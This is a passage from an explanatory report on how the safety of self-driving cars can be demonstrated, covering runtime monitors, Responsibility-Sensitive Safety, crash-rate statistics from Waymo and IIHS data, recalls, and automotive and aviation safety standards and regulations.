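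Lane markings were harder to certify because they are a convention, not a physical obstacle. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that simple image processing finds bright lines or edges in the same places. On recordings from cars that used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong lane positions but also rejected correct ones where the paint was faded or other cars hid the lines. Another test recreated an error that has steered Teslas towards concrete barriers, in which a band of sunlight on the barrier looks like a lane line. The monitor rejected the false line because the lidar points on it were above the ground. However, it took the position of the ground from the main software, so an error there could have made this check wrong.

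Certified control also assumes that the main software can supply particular sensor readings as evidence for its actions. This suits a modular or hybrid system, but the developer of a pure end-to-end network would have to add software to assemble that evidence.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for a monitor is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which comes from the 2017 Mobileye paper. It defines how a careful driver behaves in mathematical terms and proves that if everyone behaves that way, nobody crashes. Its central rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

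$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at no less than $b_{\min}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

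Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b_{\min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=15+0.25+120.1-56.25\approx 79\text{ m}.$$

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. The formula takes a few lines of code, so it is easy to prove that a monitor computes it correctly. The formula still needs realistic values, since a car on ice can't brake at 4 m/s².

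The main objection is that $v_f$ and the gap both come from perception. The monitor can allow for a bounded error. If the network may overstate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the monitor can calculate with 28 m/s instead of 30, which adds about 7 m to the minimum distance. But if the network misses the front car altogether, the monitor has no speed or gap to put into the formula. Chow and colleagues therefore classify RSS monitors as honest and sound but not verifiable, because the proof would have to include the perception networks. The experiment by Miao and colleagues supports this objection. Their controllers already contained an RSS braking rule, but 45 of the 54 runs were unsafe once networks replaced perfect perception. Some of those runs ended with the car out of its lane, which a braking rule can't prevent.

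Monitors in production cars have the same problem, although a second check will catch many errors. Waymo presents its monitor as part of its case that its AI is demonstrably safe, but the monitor is partly learned, so proving something about it involves the same difficulties as for any other neural network. A classical safety stack like NVIDIA's needs a list of nearby objects, which in today's cars usually comes from neural networks too.

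### Separate sensors

The usual response is to give the monitor its own sensors. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, a radar or lidar may still detect her because it works on different physical principles. Chow and colleagues suggest a version in which the main software only tells the monitor where to look, and the monitor takes the readings from its own sensor. The safety case still depends on those sensors being reliable.

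The Mobileye paper turns the argument into a calculation. Three separate perception systems vote, and the majority decides, so the car misses an object only if at least two systems miss it. Suppose each has a probability $p$ of a dangerous miss in an hour, and any two fail together at most $c$ times as often as they would if they were independent. The probability that the vote fails is then at most

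$$3\,c\,p^2 .$$

With $p=10^{-5}$ and full independence ($c=1$), this is $3\times10^{-10}$, which meets the paper's target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Developers could then test each system for hundreds of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole car for billions. The same calculation works for ghosts. A car that braked whenever any one system detected something, without a vote, would miss fewer objects but brake needlessly more often.

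As with the obstacle detectors for freight trains, the result depends heavily on shared causes of failure. If shared causes account for just 1% of each system's misses, $c$ rises from 1 to 1,000, and the probability rises to $3\times10^{-7}$ per hour. Besides fog, these causes include dirt that covers several sensors at once and a parked van that hides a pedestrian from all of them. Developers may also train separate networks on the same recordings, in which the same rare objects are missing or wrongly labelled. The Mobileye paper counters that different sensors fail in different ways even in the same weather. In heavy rain or snow, a camera may miss an object while a lidar reports one that isn't there, so neither error gets a majority.

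That is plausible for rain and snow, but it needs evidence for each possible cause. To meet the target with $p=10^{-5}$, a developer has to show that $c$ is at most about 3.3, which means any two systems miss the same object less than once in three billion hours. Developers can't show this through ordinary driving, because they would need about 14 billion hours without a joint miss to be 99% confident. Testing the finished car directly would take a third of that. Developers can learn more from each hour of testing by seeking out fog, glare and unusual objects, where joint failures should be most common. They would then need to know how often a car meets those conditions, and would still have tested only the causes that somebody had thought of.

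## What road mileage can and cannot show

A developer who tests the finished car on public roads doesn't have to think of every cause of failure in advance, because crashes are counted whatever their cause. The tests provide evidence for claim D, the statistical bound on the whole vehicle's rate of serious crashes. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the cars have driven and how many crashes they have had.

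### From a crash count to an upper limit

Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, and the deaths occur independently. The number of deaths in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda n=\ln 20\approx 3$. A fleet with no deaths in $n$ miles therefore has a 95% upper limit of

$$\lambda\le\frac{3}{n}.$$

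Under the statistical *rule of three*, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one death per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

A death doesn't end the test but makes it longer. After $k$ deaths the upper limit is $\mu/n$, where $\mu$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^j}{j!}=0.05 .$$

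| Deaths so far | $\mu$ | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 775 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.05 billion |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.70 billion |

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths.

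Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km, a developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres to show at the 5% significance level that an automated car does better. That is ten times the average distance between fatal accidents, whereas the rule of three requires only three times that average. A factor of ten is about right for a car twice as safe as the average driver. Such a car would have about five fatal accidents in that distance, and the upper limit on its fatal accident rate would then be 10.5 divided by the distance, which is close to the human rate.

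### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Waymo (2026)), just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The cars drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash data come from reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required operators to file since 2021. Waymo based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and traffic mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The analysis counts every crash, regardless of fault.

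The crash counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and do not account for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
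| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

There is enough data for all of these outcomes. Even three serious crashes are informative, because human drivers would have had many more over the same distance. The upper limit is $7.75/271.3$ per million miles, or one serious-injury crash per 35 million miles, compared with a human rate of about one per 4.8 million. Assuming a constant rate, Claim D has already come true for serious injuries across these five cities combined. A fourth crash would move the limit to one per 30 million miles. Outsiders can recompute the figure, since Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. However, Waymo needs the police report to classify an injury as serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get one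 in time.

For Phoenix alone, the example given for claim D was fewer than one serious-injury crash per 20 million miles. With one such crash in 92.1 million miles, the upper limit at 95% confidence is one per 19.4 million, so Waymo just misses the target. Another 2.8 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough. But a company that recalculates every week and announces the result as soon as it passes has less than 95% confidence, because it has many chances to pass by luck, so it should set the date of the count in advance.

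### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. After they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, 736 remained, of which they judged 159 to be definitely or possibly reportable.

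Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two of these crashes and were rear-ended in 13. The smaller categories contain too few crashes to show much. For example, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above.

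Waymo and the IIHS team find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes after making opposite corrections. Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's count. Waymo kept its own minor injuries and raised the human figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. With this correction and weighting by district, Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. Even with the least favourable figures, Waymo's full count and the uncorrected human rate, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55% below the human rate of 1.49. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, but all of these comparisons show one.

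Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car may be old and its driver distracted, and think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

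Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of those cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. But airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

### Why there is still no bound on deaths

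Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports three fatal crashes involving its cars. One person died in San Francisco in a collision of at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, but a comparison with human drivers has to include them because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

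Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles, which don't include Dallas. If there were no others, the upper limit is $6.30/271.3$ fatal crashes per million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million.

The usual human figure is not suitable for comparison with Waymo's because it counts deaths, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human figure as 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles on all American roads. A collision between two cars involves two vehicles, so counting vehicles gives a higher rate than counting crashes. Waymo gives US totals for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

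The IIHS data allow a better comparison. On city streets in four of Waymo's areas, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six in the distance Waymo covered. Waymo had two, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

About 14 million more miles without a fatal crash would bring the upper limit below the human rate. If fatal crashes continued at the present pace, Waymo would need about 2.4 billion miles to show that its rate is less than half the human rate.

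### Operators that don't publish their mileage

The IIHS team could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. Other US operators publish little or no mileage, and no federal rule requires them to. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that the researchers judged definitely or possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Amazon's Zoox had ten definitely or possibly reportable crashes, counting those with and without a driver on board. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China, where the American reporting order doesn't apply. A bound for any of these fleets would require both the mileage and a crash count that outsiders can check.

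*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the federal reports from all operators to compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. The comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show how safe a fleet is, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as another would have the same mix.

Raw crash counts can rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more so far in 2026. But Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months, so the rate fell from about 14 crashes per million miles to fewer than 7. Part of this fall may come from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage.

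### What a pooled crash rate leaves open

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the comparison and that recent miles carry the most weight anyway. Its cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so about 100 million of the 271.3 million date from the first half of 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. If a new version drove for a month without a serious-injury crash, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of such crashes at 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A month is therefore too short for a version to build a useful record of its own. The pooled rate applies to a new version only if it is no worse than the old software, and Waymo relies on pre-release tests to establish that.

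The rate is also specific to certain places. Waymo operates in more than ten cities, but its comparison covers five, none of which gets much snow. The comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. IIHS President David Harkey accordingly called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Finally, in an unusual situation, the software can contact a remote human assistant, who supplies information about the scene. The crash rate therefore reflects the cars and these assistants together. That is acceptable for claim D, since passengers use the whole service, but it is another reason not to attribute the result to the networks.

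### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. An NHTSA investigation documented Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update, which it said was already on all its cars by 17 November that year. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

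Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the failures didn't affect its crash rate. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 29.7 million miles, and their rates of injury crashes were 84% and 87% below the human benchmark. The crash rate can be low despite these failures because a car can pass many stopped buses before a child happens to be in front of it. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly in the Infobae article that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

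Two more recalls followed in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which were involved in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of them collisions. Waymo stopped freeway trips until it could solve the problem. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it couldn't have revealed this failure.

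The other recall began with a crash on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Its software seems to have discarded the instruction once the officer was out of view, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. This failure did enter the crash count, but only as one collision among many.

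A good crash rate does not bound any single network's error. At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. If one in 10,000 overlooked pedestrians is injured, a network that overlooks one every 1,000 hours would have overlooked about 13,600 and injured one or two. A network that overlooks one every million hours would have overlooked about 14 and probably injured nobody. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes with injuries, from all causes, are compatible with either error rate, so Claim C requires a count of the errors themselves.

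### Getting by with fewer miles

Mileage is least informative when a fleet is new. Waymo's cars had two police-reportable collisions in their first million driverless miles. This gives an upper limit on the collision rate of 6.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Waymo (2023) therefore presented these miles alongside collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes.

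Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human failings such as speeding and drunk driving. But crashes between human drivers include few, if any, that only a machine would cause, such as by driving off because the police officer is out of sight.

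A more general method splits the crash rate into two factors:

$$\lambda=\sum_i f_i\,p_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ occurs per mile, and $p_i$ is the probability that the car crashes when it does. Engineers estimate $f_i$ from ordinary driving and $p_i$ from simulation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of a car once per 100,000 miles. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 50 of 100,000 versions of this situation, the situation contributes one collision per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles to encounter the situation 100,000 times.

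Engineers can reduce the number of runs further by simulating the hardest versions more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight. If 0.1% of real pedestrians step out from behind a van, but half of the simulated ones do, each simulated collision with one of them counts as 1/500 of a collision. This technique, called *importance sampling*, gives the right average collision rate only if the 0.1% is right.

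The result is reliable only if the simulated car fails as often as the real one, which is hardest to show for perception. Many simulations skip the cameras and give the planner a correct list of objects, so they leave out perception errors. Simulations that do generate images have to lead to the same perception errors as real images, and a realistic appearance doesn't guarantee this, as with the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected. If the real car misses the pedestrian behind the van three times as often as the simulated one, the estimated collision rate for that situation may be about three times too low. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody has listed.

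Counting near misses is another way to estimate crash rates from fewer miles. Suppose that in a million miles a car comes within 1 m of a pedestrian 100 times and within 0.5 m ten times. If the count keeps falling tenfold with each half metre, the car should hit a pedestrian about once in those million miles. Statisticians have more refined versions of this extrapolation, but all assume that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. That is plausible when a car brakes slightly late, but less so when it doesn't detect the pedestrian at all. In that case the car also won't record the near miss, unless another sensor or a later review finds it.

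Fatal crashes can also be estimated from injury crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 68 crashes with nonfatal injuries for every fatal one. At the same ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would correspond to about 2.7 fatal ones, less than half of the six expected from human drivers. But the ratio depends on speed, how many cars are empty, and how many slight injuries are counted, all of which differ between Waymo and human drivers.

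Waymo's cars have now been in enough injury crashes to test some of these shortcuts. If a simulation predicts the number of them in advance, the 183 real ones are enough to check that prediction to within about 15%. The same miles include only two known deaths so far, too few to check a prediction of fatal crashes.

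## What regulators and standards accept as proof of safety

An authority that approves a vehicle before it goes on sale has little crash data, because the vehicle has barely been driven. Regulators and standards bodies therefore look mainly at how a company finds and controls hazards. Several of their documents contain numerical targets, but hardly any of these apply to neural network errors.

Four industry standards matter most for driverless cars. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

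| Standard | Edition | Subject | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second (2018), third in preparation | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Failure rates for hardware, none for software |
| ISO 21448 | First (2022) | Hazards in systems that work as designed | Developer sets them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First (2024) | Learned components in road vehicles | Developer sets them |
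| UL 4600 | Third (2023) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves | Developer sets them |

### Failure rates for chips

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. A fault that could disable the brakes at motorway speed would normally get level D, for which the standard sets a target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous random hardware failures per hour.

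If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that rate allows about three such failures a year in the whole fleet. Engineers can estimate the failure rate because chips wear out and cosmic rays flip bits in memory at fairly steady average rates. Failures in different chips are also mostly independent, so a second chip can take over when the first fails.

None of this holds for neural network errors. Apart from rounding, the same weights and the same image always give the same output. If a network mistakes an overturned lorry for open road, every car with that version will make the same mistake from the same view, and so will a copy running on a second chip. The error rate depends on how often the cars meet overturned lorries, so it can change when the fleet moves to another city, even though the computer has not changed.

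ISO 26262 classes such errors as *systematic* faults, along with programming mistakes, and sets no failure rate for them. Instead, developers have to follow prescribed methods, such as writing precise requirements, reviewing the code and running tests that execute every branch. These methods don't suit neural networks well. A network's code consists largely of multiplications and additions, and testing it on one photograph can execute nearly all of it. The network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, which no reviewer can check against a requirement such as "detect pedestrians".

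### Hazards without a fault

Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions because its engineers had designed it to. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a design rather than a malfunction. Under the standard, developers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then improve the system until the remaining risk from hazardous situations, both known and unknown, is acceptable.

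The developer decides what is acceptable and has to justify the choice. An annex to the standard contains a calculation that converts an acceptable rate of harm, $A$, into a limit $R$ on how often the system may behave hazardously:

$$R=\frac{A}{p_E\,p_C\,p_S}.$$

Here $p_E$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, $p_C$ the probability that nobody manages to prevent the accident, and $p_S$ the probability that the injury is severe. Suppose a company accepts one serious injury per 100 million hours from overlooked pedestrians. If the product of the three probabilities is one in 100, the system may overlook a pedestrian once per million hours, as in the example for claim C. If the product is one in 10,000, the limit is once per 10,000 hours, and 46,000 hours of error-free driving are enough to show with 99% confidence that the system meets it.

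A company that follows ISO 21448 conscientiously could therefore produce evidence for claim C. But it could also argue that most undetected pedestrians are not harmed, and so reduce the evidence it needs by a factor of 100. An outsider would find that argument hard to dispute.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO standards to machine learning. Developers have to specify which situations the training data must include, check that the data includes them, and derive safety requirements for the network from those for the vehicle. They may express a requirement as a maximum error rate, but the document doesn't prescribe one. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), an interim document that ISO has to review within three years, so ISO should decide on its future by the end of 2027. A related document from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness.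 It could help a developer present evidence for claim A, but it has no pass mark.

UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For example, a company that claims its network misses a pedestrian at most once in a million hours could count how often the lidar detects someone the network missed. The standard lets the company decide whether to make such a numerical claim.

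### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members adopted the same rules under two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members, including the EU countries and Japan, require type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition.

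Regulation No. 185 has not yet taken effect. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it enters into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The Global Technical Regulation isn't binding by itself, and each country has to decide how much of it to write into national law.

The rules require a vehicle to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq, manufacturers must submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Auditors also examine the *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Once the vehicles are on sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

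Bennett Jones also concludes that the rules prescribe no fixed performance metrics, and the forum's own records largely support this. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the minutes of a March 2026 session in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In them, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A late amendment to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set a deceleration value of 4 m/s² in one annex and a recording period for camera images of seven seconds before and after an event, but neither number limits how wrong a network may be.

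Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept rather than a number, and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. One company might compare its crash rate with that of a group of human drivers, while another might model how a good driver reacts. The draft doesn't favour either approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

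An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, is more specific. It has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must avoid any collision that a careful driver would avoid, and the regulation includes a model of that driver. The modelled driver takes 0.4 s to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 s to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the system's top speed is 60 km/h, its sensors must also have a range of at least 46 m for detecting vehicles ahead, which the authority checks in a test.

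This detection range is the closest these UN rules come to a limit on perception errors, but it isn't an error bound in the sense of claim C. Even if the sensors detect the target in ten out of ten test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 26%, and that limit applies only to the conditions on the test track.

### Learning after approval

The Bennett Jones summary also mentions a restriction on software that changes its own driving behaviour on the road. Its heading calls this a prohibition, but the sentence below describes an assumption that the software won't learn in the vehicle. Either way, the restriction covers learning in the car, not retraining by the developer, who can send new weights to the whole fleet overnight.

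Regulators must decide whether each retrained version of a network needs its own approval. In a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that it does if the software is relevant to type approval. A Dutch presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposed a looser "AI Management System", under which authorities would examine how a company handles its data, training and updates. One stated advantage is that updated models wouldn't need re-approval.

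That would save a lot of paperwork for a company that retrains every few weeks. The approval would also not depend on any particular set of weights. A proof for claim B holds only for the weights the verifier analysed, so an authority that adopted the Dutch approach would have little use for one unless the company repeated it with every update.

### The EU, China and the United States

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. An annex gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation and allows manufacturers to justify other measures. The target applies to the whole vehicle, so it corresponds to claim D. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate it with 95% confidence. At 20 mph that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's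 total by June 2026. No manufacturer can drive that far before its first approval, so manufacturers have to rely on simulation and analysis to show that they meet the target.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 applies from 1 July 2027. China helped write the global rules with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs record that in January 2026 China's representative described a national regulation, apparently this one, as based on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions. More detail may mean more fixed tests, but fixed tests alone wouldn't satisfy claim E.

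The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a defect. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing from March, says the country still has no federal regulation for automated driving systems. The American vote for the global rules doesn't create one by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a member country is expected to start incorporating all or part of a new global regulation, or explain in writing why it can't.

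For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. The agency is taking comments until July 2027. Claim E could come true in a state sooner than at the federal level, because some states require permits. For example, to deploy driverless cars in California, a company has to certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe, but it doesn't have to submit an error bound for any network.

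### What aviation has tried

Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. As in ISO 26262, the numerical limit applies to hardware, while software has to meet requirements on how engineers develop and test it. But aviation has more experience than the car industry with mathematical proofs. Airbus replaced some tests of individual software units on the A380 with proofs, and DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, sets out how companies can do this.

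Those proofs concern code that engineers wrote by hand. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined whether the approach could extend to neural networks. Their example was a network that estimates from sensor readings how long a mechanical part will last. They used verifiers to check, among other things, that a small change in the readings changes the estimate only slightly, and that the estimate doesn't go up when the signs of wear get worse.

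The property about wear is useful because engineers can state it without knowing the correct answer for any particular part. Camera images have no obvious equivalent, since no simple rule relates a pixel's brightness to a cyclist's distance. The maintenance network also has far fewer inputs than a camera network.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, comes closer to claim C than any of the car rules. One of its objectives is for the applicant to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. PAC-Bayes bounds are of this type, but EASA doesn't prescribe a value. The paper covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one, not systems that replace the pilot. It is guidance, not law, although EASA proposed in November 2025 to develop it into formal specifications.

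An aviation authority can ask for a bound on a neural network's error, but there is still no public record of EASA approving a safety-critical learned component on the basis of such a bound or a formal proof. ACAS Xu, which is often used to test verification methods, is not a precedent, because the standard for that system uses lookup tables and the networks are compressed versions of them made by researchers.

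### Auditing the company or measuring the car

Supporters of process-based approval argue that it is the only workable option before a vehicle goes on sale. Crashes are too rare to count at that stage, and a public test set would soon be useless because developers could train their networks on it. An audit also works for any design, including an end-to-end network with no intermediate outputs to check. At a UN meeting in 2021, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the Russian expert said the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify and suggested using audits to manage the risk. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the new rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety".

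Critics can object that an audit doesn't measure the remaining risk. Two companies with equally good procedures could both pass even if one's network missed pedestrians a thousand times as often as the other's. Auditors may also not know what to look for. A proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, states that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing the development of AI features. Britain has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Since countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient decision in one country can put a vehicle on the road in dozens of others.

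A well-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the team who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft must be safe because it had been in service for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. The organisations that should have caught these failings accepted the safety case anyway.

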